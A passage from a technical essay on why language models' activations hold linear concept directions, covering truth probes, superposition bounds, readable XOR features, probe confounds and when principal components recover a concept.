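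They also tested a real model, LLaMA-2-7B. They averaged the difference between the context vectors of French and Spanish versions of the same passages and compared the result with the token differences for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish token difference matched best, with a cosine of roughly 0.35. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the alignment is well above chance, but it is far weaker than in the simulations.

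Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is not specific to an architecture, but their formula already includes a linear readout, the dot product $f(x) \cdot g(y)$. Saurez and colleagues present their MLP experiment as a test of the training account against the architectural one, but replacing the linear output layer takes the model outside the setting that Jiang and colleagues analyse. The two accounts are largely compatible, because the linear readout favours parallel differences and gradient descent finds them.

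A bigger difficulty, which Lee and colleagues point out, is that proofs of this kind concern only the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy and refusal worked best at layer 15. Most of the nonlinear representations that Lee and colleagues list come from the last layer, where the proofs would suggest linear ones. Lee and colleagues leave this mismatch as an open problem.

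Newer theory studies how linear structure develops. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive exact solutions for the training dynamics. *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization* (2026) finds that deep networks learn to transform their representations layer by layer until they are linear in the training target, which in a language model is the next token. Truth and sentiment may be intermediate results that the model finishes computing halfway through its layers and then converts into token scores, though this is only a guess. If so, their linear separation would peak in the middle layers.

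### How a truth direction could form

These arguments apply to concepts that affect the next token. Truth isn't obviously one of them, because a statement such as "The city of Paris is in Japan" is already complete when the model reaches the full stop. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that truth still helps predict later text, because one false statement makes it more likely that the next is false too.

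The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Of the event mentions labelled as certain, about 2.1% were marked as not having happened. If these were spread at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both marked this way would be 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. However, the labels apply to events rather than claims, so the strike in "The strike did not take place" is marked as not having happened even if the sentence is true. The data therefore only indirectly support the idea that untrue claims cluster.

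Ravfogel and colleagues built the idea into a toy dataset. Each sequence has a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices a wrong first attribute can therefore stop relying on its memory for the second. If there are many possible attributes, this saves

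$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per sequence. The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99% of them are.

In the simplest version of the model, a single attention layer adds up contributions from the subject $x$ and the attribute $y$. Let $e_x$ be the input vector for the subject, $u_y$ the output vector for the attribute, and $g(x)$ the correct attribute for $x$. After training, the sum of the contributions is approximately

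$$\big(a\,u_{g(x)} - b\,u_y\big) + \big(c\,e_{g^{-1}(y)} - d\,e_x\big)$$

where the coefficients $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are all positive. The subject contributes the attribute that the model expects, and the attribute contributes the subject to which it belongs. If $y$ is correct, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the same as $x$ and $g(x)$ is the same as $y$, so the terms cancel in pairs. If $y$ is wrong, four different vectors remain and the sum is longer.

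A difference in length alone doesn't give a linear separation. If all four coefficients are 1, the sum is zero for every true statement and has length 2 for every false one. The false statements surround the true ones, so no flat boundary can separate them. But the model then normalizes the activation by dividing it by its length. Suppose every activation also has a component of length 1 along a fixed direction, such as the vector that marks the token's position. A true statement then has total length 1 and a false one has $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$. After normalization, the fixed component is 1 for true statements and $1/2.24 \approx 0.45$ for false ones, so a threshold at 0.7 separates them perfectly. The model benefits because normalization also raises the score of the memorized answer after a true statement relative to its score after a false one.

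Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer model on sequences built from 512 subjects and 512 attributes, 99% of them true. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. A linear separation between true and false sequences appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model became less confident after false statements. A probe on the activations before the normalization step did no better than guessing, as predicted. The separation never appeared when the training data contained only true sequences.

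Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same phases when trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on a single relation, such as a person's field of work. The experiments therefore don't explain the most striking finding about the LLaMA-2 probes, that they also worked on other kinds of statement.

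Llama 3 8B's behavior, at least, fits the hypothesis. After two false sentences, the probability it gave to a correct answer was about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a forum post, reports a related signal in Llama 3.2 1B. In most of the model's later layers, a linear map from the activation at a token explained more than 60% of the variance in the score the model had given that token one step earlier. Large models can therefore keep a linear trace of how well the last token matched their prediction, which is the kind of comparison the toy mechanism depends on. That trace alone can't explain the LLaMA-2 truth probes, because truth and probability were negatively correlated on negated statements.

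### Common and useful directions

A model can't give every concept a clean direction, so a theory of training should also explain which concepts get one. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, presented at ICML 2026, starts from a fixed dictionary of possible directions and a bottleneck with few dimensions, and shows that training preferentially keeps directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the directions are at right angles to each other, the product of how common a direction is and how useful it is determines whether training keeps it.

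Suppose one feature matters in 10% of contexts and reduces the loss by 0.02 bits each time, while another matters in 0.1% of contexts and reduces it by 1 bit. On average, the first reduces the loss by 0.002 bits per token and the second by 0.001, so a model with room for only one has a lower loss if it represents the first.

When the directions are correlated, individual named features have no rank, and the theory instead identifies a subspace after correcting for the correlations. The paper tested the prediction on synthetic data, on transformers trained for the purpose and on pretrained language models. In all three, linear probes were best at reading the directions that the theory identified.

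Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion from a table of which words follow which contexts in the training data. Each row is a word, each column is a context, and an entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 if not. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. Singular value decomposition breaks the resulting table into patterns, much as PCA does, and gives each pattern a strength. In their analysis, the model's word and context vectors come to encode these patterns, and the model learns the stronger ones first.

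For example, take the words "dog", "shark", "rose" and "oak" and six contexts of the form "The organism that … is". Two contexts ("moves about" and "eats other organisms") allow only the animals, and two ("grows roots" and "has green leaves") allow only the plants. The last two, "has fur" and "has gills", allow only "dog" and only "shark", respectively. The strongest pattern across the four words, with a strength of 2.12, is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants. The next, with a strength of 1, is (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates the dog from the shark. Nobody gave the model either distinction as a label. The animal–plant distinction is stronger because it helps predict the next word in all six contexts, while the other helps in only two.

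The analysis assumes that the context vectors can take any value and that there are at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary. LLaMA-2-7B is far from meeting the second condition, with 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 tokens.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the idea that a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three directions in a plane can be spaced 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, a probe along its direction reads 1 and the other two read −0.5. If the first two are present, their probes each read 0.5 and the third reads −1, so a threshold at zero still works. But if all three are present, the directions add up to zero and every probe reads 0. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, which seems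 plausible for language, since any sentence involves very few of all possible concepts.

In general, the activation is a sum of directions,

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where each column of the matrix $A$ is one feature's direction and $z(x)$ lists the values of the features, most of them zero. More than one choice of $A$ and $z$ could produce the same activations, so the formula alone doesn't determine what the features are. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests a way to choose. Suppose a well-behaved dictionary of features describes every input exactly with at most $K$ of them. Any dictionary with even one feature fewer that still describes every input exactly must then use twice as many features for some input.

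### Storing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse because of superposition. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers each feature's value. The direction that stores a feature can differ from the one that reads it out, and the two properties can require different numbers of dimensions.

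One of their examples has the features "cat" and "happy". To add numbers, suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). A probe along (1, 0) would respond to both. The right probe for "cat" is (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). A feature's probe needs to be at right angles to the other features' storage directions. Logistic regression makes the same kind of correction when it tilts away from an unrelated feature. A probe can even work when it is almost at right angles to its own feature's storage direction, but this requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length 1 and the error is close to zero, the probe and storage direction must nearly coincide.

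Suppose there are $m$ possible features, at most $k$ of them are present in any text, and the decoder must recover each value to within $\epsilon$. If the decoder can use any method, classical results show that it needs only a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$. For linear decoders, Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough and at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed when any method is allowed, and roughly quadruples them when the decoder must be linear.

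For the upper bound, they give each feature a random direction of length 1. If no two directions have a dot product larger than $\epsilon/k$, then $k$ features together can disturb a reading by less than $\epsilon$. Random directions satisfy this with a probability above zero once

$$d = \frac{4k^2\ln m}{\epsilon^2}$$

The lower bound holds because, with too few dimensions, some feature's probe must respond noticeably to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so a text containing those $k$ features produces an error larger than $\epsilon$.

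Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1). A threshold at 0.5 then separates the two cases if the error stays below 0.5, which gives the following numbers of dimensions.

| Features present at once | Enough for a million features | Enough for a billion features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 885 | 1,327 |
| 5 | 5,527 | 8,290 |
| 10 | 22,105 | 33,158 |
| 20 | 88,420 | 132,629 |

Multiplying the number of features by a thousand increases the number of dimensions the random construction uses by only half. But for a million features, with 10 present at once, it uses more than five times the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. That many dimensions is sufficient, but carefully chosen directions can work with fewer.

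The table covers the worst case, in which all the disturbances have the same sign. With random directions, they mostly cancel. If 100 features are present in 4,096 dimensions, the error of a reading has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{99/4096} \approx 0.16$, and a threshold at 0.5 gives the wrong answer about once in 1,500 readings. A probe for one concept can therefore separate it almost perfectly despite a lot of overlap between features. Across a million features, though, the same error rate means about 650 mistakes on every text.

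The gap between the bounds also means that a model can store a feature along a direction even if no linear probe can read it accurately, because too many other features overlap with it. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies if the features are binary and the decoder adds a threshold and a nonlinear function, so a single layer of neurons has much the same limit as a probe.

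### Which concepts should be readable

If the view is right, linear probes should work best for concepts that are common in the training data, help to predict later text and reach later layers through linear reads. The topic of a scientific abstract readily meets these conditions, since it affects which technical terms come next. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear map could take a subject to the related object if the pair often appeared together in the training data, as countries and capitals do, but not if the pair was rare, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though models had learned both relations well, so a model can learn a fact without representing it linearly. The link between frequency and linear representation is still only a correlation.

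Features that don't help predict the next token are harder to explain. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies them in a small transformer trained on the moves of Othello games. Many squares on the board have no effect on which moves are legal next, so a perfect next-move predictor could ignore them. Linear probes can still read the state of these squares, although less accurately than the state of squares that do affect the legal moves.

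Rofin and colleagues traced the training signal behind each feature to three sources. The direct source is the prediction of the next token. Pre-caching comes from later predictions, because attention lets later tokens use what the model computed earlier. Circuit sharing occurs because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others where it isn't. For the squares with no effect on the next move, the 95% interval for the direct influence included zero (−4.69 to 2.74), while the intervals for pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) were above zero.

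Rofin and colleagues also blocked these sources during training in simpler tasks. In one task, each sequence begins with random tokens and then repeats whichever token has been most frequent. During the random half, the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one, but probes can read it from a normally trained model. The probes did much worse when the researchers blocked pre-caching and used separate weights for the two halves.

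Pre-caching fits the view that training makes useful concepts readable, as long as "useful" includes useful for predicting later tokens. Circuit sharing fits less well, because a probe can read a concept that is useful at some positions even at positions where it isn't. Neither pre-caching nor circuit sharing obviously explains why probes can sometimes read the XOR of two unrelated features (whether exactly one of them is present), since no prediction seems to need it.

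## The view that probes read by-products and correlates

When a probe can read the XOR of two unrelated features, that XOR could be a by-product of computations the model does for other reasons. Probes can also succeed by reading correlates of a concept, such as a difference in vocabulary between the two sets of texts.

### Why XOR is a hard case

Rohin Shah suggested in a comment thread that when a model linearly encodes two features $a$ and $b$, it may also linearly encode their XOR, which is whether exactly one of them is present. The thread was about a Google DeepMind paper he had worked on, about finding truth directions without labels. He claimed this only for the paper's setting, but guessed that the pattern was common. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported that Shah was right. Sam Marks, who had worked on *The Geometry of Truth*,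 had thought the claim was absurd and run the experiments to refute it.

The claim is surprising because a probe can't get XOR from $a$ and $b$ alone. Write 1 for present and 0 for absent, and suppose the activation contains only a direction for $a$ and a direction for $b$. Any probe's score is then $s(a,b) = w_a a + w_b b + c$, and

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

because both sides equal $w_a + w_b + 2c$. An XOR probe needs both scores on the left to be negative and both on the right to be positive, which is impossible. AND and OR cause no such trouble. If the activations form four tight clusters, a probe can add up $a$ and $b$ and use a threshold of 1.5 for AND or 0.5 for OR.

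OR and XOR differ only when both features are present. If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that reads OR gets the XOR label right 75% of the time. A linear probe can do much better only if the activation contains something that depends on the combination, such as a direction for $ab$, since XOR equals $a + b - 2ab$.

### The experiment and the shuffled network

Marks reused the city statements and their negations, putting "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He fitted probes to LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the texts, and tested them on the other 20%. The most important label was the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word 'not'", which has no obvious use in predicting text.

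The XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect. They also worked when the name came at the end of the statement, and when the texts were random passages followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In another version, Marks split the statements into negated and plain, and subtracted each group's average activation from that group's activations. This removed the difference in means that a probe could use to detect "not", but probes could still read the XOR of "not" and the name.

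Some XORs in this experiment have a natural meaning. The XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true" is whether the city lies in the named country, which the model presumably has to work out before it can judge the statement. Truth is equally the XOR of that match and the presence of "not". The name and the negation make a better test because their XOR has no such natural meaning.

Marks considered whether passing $a$ and $b$ through many layers of nonlinear functions in a high-dimensional space might be enough to make their XOR readable. To check, he shuffled the entries of each of LLaMA-2-13B's weight matrices along the last dimension, which destroys what the model has learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still read the name and the word "not", which isn't surprising, since a given token always starts out as the same vector. But the XOR probe did not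 beat the 75% that OR achieves, and the truth probe failed as well. In this network, dimension and depth without training were not enough to make XOR or truth readable.

Random networks can make XORs readable under other conditions. A commenter on the post passed vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random layers and found that XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a general result from the theory of random features, that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of a random nonlinear network's input if the network is rich and wide enough. In the paper's simulation, the inputs varied in only two ways, and a probe could recover both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 features wide. Sentences vary in far more ways, which may be why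 5,120 dimensions weren't enough in the shuffled LLaMA.

### Odd scores and a partial failure to replicate

Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, although a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%. Marks traced this to how he had split the data. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a random split puts eight in the training set. If those eight include all five true statements, a probe may learn to associate "India" with true. It would then get both test statements wrong, because both are false. In a small balanced dataset, any imbalance in the training set produces the opposite imbalance in the test set.

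The coin-toss argument doesn't apply here, because the test labels aren't independent of the training labels. This flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain why the XOR probes were near-perfect, but it does make the failures on the shuffled network a little harder to interpret. As a check, Marks repeated the comparison on 10,000 random passages with the "true"/"false" and "banana"/"shed" endings. He thought a more thorough test would need features that don't depend on single words.

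Another commenter repeated the name experiment on a different, unnamed model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews and probing for the XOR of the speaker's name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the name and the sentiment were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 75%. If the model had encoded that XOR cleanly, the XOR probe should have been about as accurate as the sentiment probe. The commenter had low confidence in the result. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, other commenters found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. So the effect seems real in LLaMA-2-13B, but the claim that it holds for "arbitrary features" is too strong.

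### How an unused XOR could become readable

One proposal is that computations interfere with each other. Attention heads and neurons serve many features at once, so a model may write $a$ into the residual stream slightly differently when $b$ is also present. Suppose $a$ adds (1, 0, 0) to the activation, $b$ adds (0, 1, 0), and the two together add a further (0, 0, 0.1). A probe can then compute

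$$x_1 + x_2 - 20x_3 = a + b - 2ab$$

which is exactly XOR. The weight of 20 also multiplies any other variation in the third coordinate, so the interference has to be consistent. This would explain why XOR is readable but accounts for little of the variance.

Marks put the most weight on a different proposal, though he wasn't satisfied with it. A model might compute many features that correlate with the combination of $a$ and $b$ beyond their correlation with each one separately. For instance, a feature for the basketball player Michael Jordan responds to "Michael" together with "Jordan". A probe could add up many weaker features of this kind, just as it can add up a thousand weak cues. The shuffled network is no evidence against this, because it has no learned features to add up. But near-perfect accuracy would require many suitable features or a few very clean ones, and it isn't clear why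 a model would have them for "Alice" and "not".

The model might also compute many combinations of features in early layers and use only a few of them later. This could be efficient because early layers process a token before the model has computed which combinations will matter. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that if few features are present at once, a single layer can make the AND of every pair of $m$ features linearly readable with a number of neurons that grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$. With a thousand times as many features, there are a million times as many pairs, but the layer needs only about a hundred times as many neurons.

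That is a mathematical construction. To see what training finds, Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons to output the AND of each pair among 100 on/off inputs, three of which were on at a time. Each neuron ended up giving every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, with no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, one for each combination of weights. If we ignore the other inputs and assume that each neuron adds 0.05 to its weighted sum and outputs zero if the result is negative, the groups respond as follows.

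| Inputs on | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four columns are $p$, $q$, $r$ and $t$, then AND is $4(p - q - r + t)$, which the network learned to output. XOR is $\frac{20}{3}(q + r - 2t)$, although nobody trained the network to compute it. As Newgas points out, other weights on the same neurons can produce any other truth table for the two inputs. But XOR needs a weight vector of length 16.3, compared with 6.8 for reading the first input alone, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will tend to learn the basic feature when both fit the labels.

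This is the clearest demonstration that a network can make XOR readable even when it has no use for it. The result may not carry over to language models, because this network was trained to compute pairwise ANDs rather than to predict text. The circuit also broke down when 10 or more of the 100 inputs were on, and the network began to use cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying the sum by 0.4.

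None of these proposals requires a model to encode every possible combination. Thirty features have 435 pairs but more than a billion larger combinations. Shah expected XORs of three or more features to be weaker or absent, either because interference fades with each further step or because such combinations are rarely useful.

### What a small XOR direction does to transfer

If every XOR had a direction as large as those of the basic features, probes should fail whenever an unrelated feature changes. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for $a$ on texts where $b$ is always absent. On these texts, $a$ and the XOR of $a$ and $b$ have the same value, so the training data can't distinguish them, but they have opposite values on texts where $b$ is present.

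To see how much this matters, let $A$ and $B$ be 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent. Their product $AB$ is −1 when exactly one is present. Let the average activation for each combination be

$$h = A\,u + B\,v + s\,AB\,x$$

where $u$, $v$ and $x$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $s$ is the size of the XOR direction relative to the others. If $B$ is always −1 in training, the mean difference for $A$ is $2(u - s\,x)$. When $B$ flips to 1, the actual difference between the classes becomes $2(u + s\,x)$. The signal that the probe keeps is proportional to

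$$(u - s\,x)\cdot(u + s\,x) = 1 - s^2$$

The table shows results with equal, independent noise added in every direction. At this noise level, the classes would be four standard deviations apart if there were no XOR direction.

| Relative size $s$ | Signal kept, $1 - s^2$ | Accuracy with $b$ as in training | Accuracy after $b$ flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 98.2% | 95.9% |
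| 0.7 | 51% | 99.3% | 79.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 99.8% | 50% |

The problem doesn't show up in ordinary held-out accuracy, which even rises with $s$ because the probe can also use the XOR direction to classify the familiar texts correctly.

The effect on a probe therefore depends on how much variance lies along the XOR direction. This is $s^2$ times the variance along a basic direction, or 9% at $s = 0.3$, and at that size flipping one unrelated feature hardly affects a probe. In Marks's principal component plots, "not" lay along PC1 and the name along PC3, while their XOR became visible only from about PC6 onwards. A truth probe he trained on the "Alice" statements also worked well on the "Bob" statements, as expected if the relevant XOR is small.

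Probes trained on plain statements did less well on negated ones, which may be because the truth axis points in a different direction for each. The formula gives the truth axes for $B = -1$ and $B = 1$ a cosine of $(1 - s^2)/(1 + s^2)$, which is zero when $s = 1$. Marks and Tegmark found these two axes roughly at right angles in the same model at layer 12, so the XOR direction for truth and "not" is about as large as the truth direction ($s \approx 1$). This makes sense if the model stores the match between city and country about as strongly as it stores truth.

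The effects of small XOR directions could still add up. If $n$ unrelated features each have their own XOR direction of size $s$, and all of them are constant in training and flip in the test, the remaining signal is $1 - ns^2$. At $s = 0.3$, eleven such features reduce the signal to 1%, and a twelfth makes it negative, so the probe is systematically wrong. A new topic changes many features at once, so successful transfer between topics implies that most XOR directions are much smaller than 0.3 or don't exist.

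One remedy is to build the training set so that $b$ is present in half of the texts of each class. The $x$ terms then cancel, and the mean difference points along $u$. Marks and Tegmark relied on the same cancellation when they trained probes on statements together with their opposites. A researcher can balance a few features this way, but not every feature a model encodes.

### When the two sets of texts differ in other ways

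A more ordinary problem is that a probe can detect a correlate of a concept instead of the concept itself. Toxic comments contain different words from polite ones, and the positive and negative examples in real datasets often come from different sources.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that a small set of early-layer features that respond to derogatory words largely accounted for a toxicity probe's confidence (correlation 0.89). The pattern held across all 25 layers. Two other features counted against toxicity and in favour of truthfulness, apparently because they respond to neutral, factual wording. A truthfulness probe that relies on them could score a neutrally worded falsehood too highly.

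Related concepts can depend on the same evidence even when the dataset has no flaws. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports successful probes in 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases from arithmetic problems, or 89%. But for most pairs of concepts, the probes' directions were more closely aligned than chance would predict, partly because the concepts depend on the same digits. In an addition, for example, the units digits determine both the last digit of the answer and whether there is a carry. Much of the success of a probe for the carry may therefore come from what the model stores about the digits themselves.

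An obvious precaution is to measure how well a classifier can separate the texts without the model, and to credit the probe only with the rest. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried this on benchmark contamination, the problem of test questions turning up in a model's training data. The probe has to tell questions the model may have seen from similar ones it has not. For the comparison classifier, Braun combined the average of the token vectors before any layer has processed them, short strings of characters, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that a separate model assigns to the text. If $\mathrm{BA}$ is the average of the accuracies on the two sets, the excess separability at layer $\ell$ is

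$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\text{nuis}}$$

where "nuis" stands for these nuisance features.

The subtraction was unusable as a test. In simulations where the sets differed only on the surface, Braun tested the largest excess across layers and aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 3% with 96 nuisance features and 98.8% with 1,200. The surface difference was the same in both cases, but the classifier with 1,200 features had more estimation error, which lowered its accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0% and made the probe appear to have an advantage.

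Braun therefore tested how the probe's accuracy varies from layer to layer, using weights that sum to zero so that $\mathrm{BA}_{\text{nuis}}$ cancels. He then subtracted a baseline from the result. To get the baseline, he split the unseen texts into two groups that differ on the surface and probed for that difference.

On WikiMIA, a widely used set that separates seen from unseen texts by date, the text-only classifier was about 86% accurate for the two small Pythia models tested. On texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large text collection, it scored between 49.0% and 52.1%, which is chance level. Across six tests, the baseline tended to vary more between layers when the text-only classifier was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.87. A flat baseline would therefore have been most misleading where the seen and unseen texts were worst matched.

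The best-controlled data came from a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had inserted a random half of a benchmark into its training text. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, normally strong evidence that the probe had found something. But the baseline is itself an estimate, and its random variation was 1.3 to 1.56 times as large as the variation the test had allowed for. Accounting for this raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion. With well-matched texts, no reliable signal remained, even though some of the texts had appeared 50 times in training.

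This study is by one researcher, uses small models, and tests whether a model has seen a text rather than whether the text is true. The text-only classifier is still an easy and useful check for concept probes. Like an untrained network, it should fail on unfamiliar statements about cities. But it should do well on toxicity, partly because derogatory words are some of what makes a comment toxic, so subtracting its accuracy from the probe's would remove part of the concept along with the confound.

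### What each side can explain

Those who think that training builds concept directions can reasonably reply to much of this that the by-products themselves come from training. Shuffling LLaMA-2-13B's weights made both the XOR and the truth value unreadable, so the XOR result is weak evidence that a big enough network makes everything readable. The result also doesn't contradict the account by Jiang and colleagues, which does not rule out directions for features that have no effect on the next token.

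The correlates argument also assumes linear structure. If a toxicity probe is reading derogatory vocabulary, the model must encode that vocabulary in a form that a weighted sum can recover. The argument casts doubt on the name researchers give a direction, but it does not explain why there is a readable direction at all.

The amount of variance a concept explains can also be used to support the training view. Kutluozen and colleagues compared networks with 1,024 features, and a linear probe could read the same two quantities almost perfectly from each one. Those quantities explained about 20% of the variance in the random network's features, 78% after training, and 99% after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training greatly increased the quantities' share of the representation while barely changing the probe's accuracy. By the same kinds of measurement, six pretrained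 vision models had more structure than a random network would have, but far less than if the chosen quantities dominated the representation. These results may not hold for language models.

The by-products view is better at explaining why probes can read features that seem to have no use, and why some probes fail when an apparently irrelevant feature changes. Like the weak-cues account, it has more difficulty explaining why some truth probes transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations. If models compute combinations in bulk, then pruning a model, or training a smaller one to imitate it, should remove the unused XORs first, as one commenter pointed out. The toy networks don't test this prediction. A language model that kept its unused XORs after heavy pruning would be evidence against the bulk-computation idea.

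## Why the first principal components often find the concept

A linear probe is trained on labelled texts, so it can learn to separate them by the labelled concept and disregard their other differences. PCA uses no labels and picks directions by variance alone, so if true and false statements separate on PC1, the difference between them must be among the largest sources of variance in the data. This is surprising at first, because activations also vary with topic, grammar, tone, length and much else.

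### How much variance a concept adds

Suppose a share $p$ of the statements is true. The average true activation differs from the overall average by $(1-p)\delta$, and the average false one differs from it by $-p\delta$. The gap between the classes therefore contributes

$$p(1-p)^2\,\delta\delta^{T} + (1-p)p^2\,\delta\delta^{T} = p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{T}$$

to the covariance of all the activations. Adding the spread inside the classes gives

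$$C = \Sigma + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{T}$$

The concept adds variance only along the mean difference, and the amount is $p(1-p)|\delta|^2$. In the simplest case, $\delta$ points along one of the principal axes of $\Sigma$, with a within-class variance of $\sigma^2$. PC1 is then the concept direction if

$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)|\delta|^2 > \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest variance in any other direction, such as one for topic. Since $d' = |\delta|/\sigma$, the left side equals $\sigma^2\,(1 + p(1-p)\,d'^2)$.

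When the classes are the same size, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4. At $d' = 4$, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies 97.7% of statements correctly, and the variance along the concept direction is $5\sigma^2$. Any nuisance with a standard deviation more than $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ times $\sigma$ has more variance than that, so a concept can be almost perfectly separable and still not appear on PC1. A two-dimensional plot still shows the concept on one of its axes if the concept has more variance than the second-largest nuisance.

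Class balance also matters. If only 1% of the texts express the concept, $p(1-p)$ falls to 0.0099. For the concept direction to have more variance than a nuisance direction with variance $10\sigma^2$, the class averages must be more than 6 standard deviations apart when the classes are equal in size, and more than 30 when one class makes up 1% of the texts.

In the earlier example with eight statements, the mean difference isn't a principal axis of $\Sigma$, and PC1 lies between the mean difference and the direction that varies most within the classes. That direction is the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 9. The concept adds $0.25 \times 25 = 6.25$ along (1, 0). PC1 is about (0.90, 0.44), 26 degrees from the mean difference and 19 degrees from the diagonal.

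### How far apart the classes must be in a finite sample

The condition assumes that the researcher knows the true covariance. In practice there are often fewer texts than dimensions, and chance alone makes some directions look much more variable than others. For example, LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, and the main city dataset has about 1,500 texts. Even if every direction had a true variance of 1, the largest variance in a sample of that size would be about 8.

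Statisticians study this problem with the spiked covariance model, in which the noise is equal in every direction and one direction, the spike, has some extra variance $\theta$. For two equal classes with a within-class variance of 1, $\theta = d'^2/4$. A standard result for large $n$ and $d$ is that PC1 carries information about the spike only if

$$\theta > \sqrt{d/n}$$

Below this threshold, PC1 is nearly at right angles to the true direction. Above it, the cosine between the two is approximately

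$$\cos = \sqrt{\frac{1 - (d/n)/\theta^2}{1 + (d/n)/\theta}}$$

Here $d/n$ is 3.41 and its square root is 1.85, so the class averages must be more than $2\sqrt{1.85} \approx 2.7$ standard deviations apart for PC1 to carry any signal. If they are 4 standard deviations apart, $\theta$ is 4 and the cosine is $\sqrt{0.787/1.853} \approx 0.65$.

The table compares PC1 with a mean-difference probe fitted on the same 1,500 texts. The accuracies are for new texts, classified using a threshold halfway between the class averages.

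| Distance between averages, d' | Best possible accuracy | Mean-difference probe | PC1 | Cosine of PC1 with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 68% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 93% | 83% | 71% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 90% | 0.65 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 0.83 |

Labels make a big difference when the classes are close together, but PCA does almost as well without them when the classes are far apart. Adding texts lowers the threshold only slowly, since halving it takes 16 times as many.

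Real activations are noisier in some directions than others, with much of their variance in relatively few. This reduces the effective number of dimensions but also creates stronger nuisance variation, so the figures in the table are only a rough guide.

### What contrast sets hold fixed

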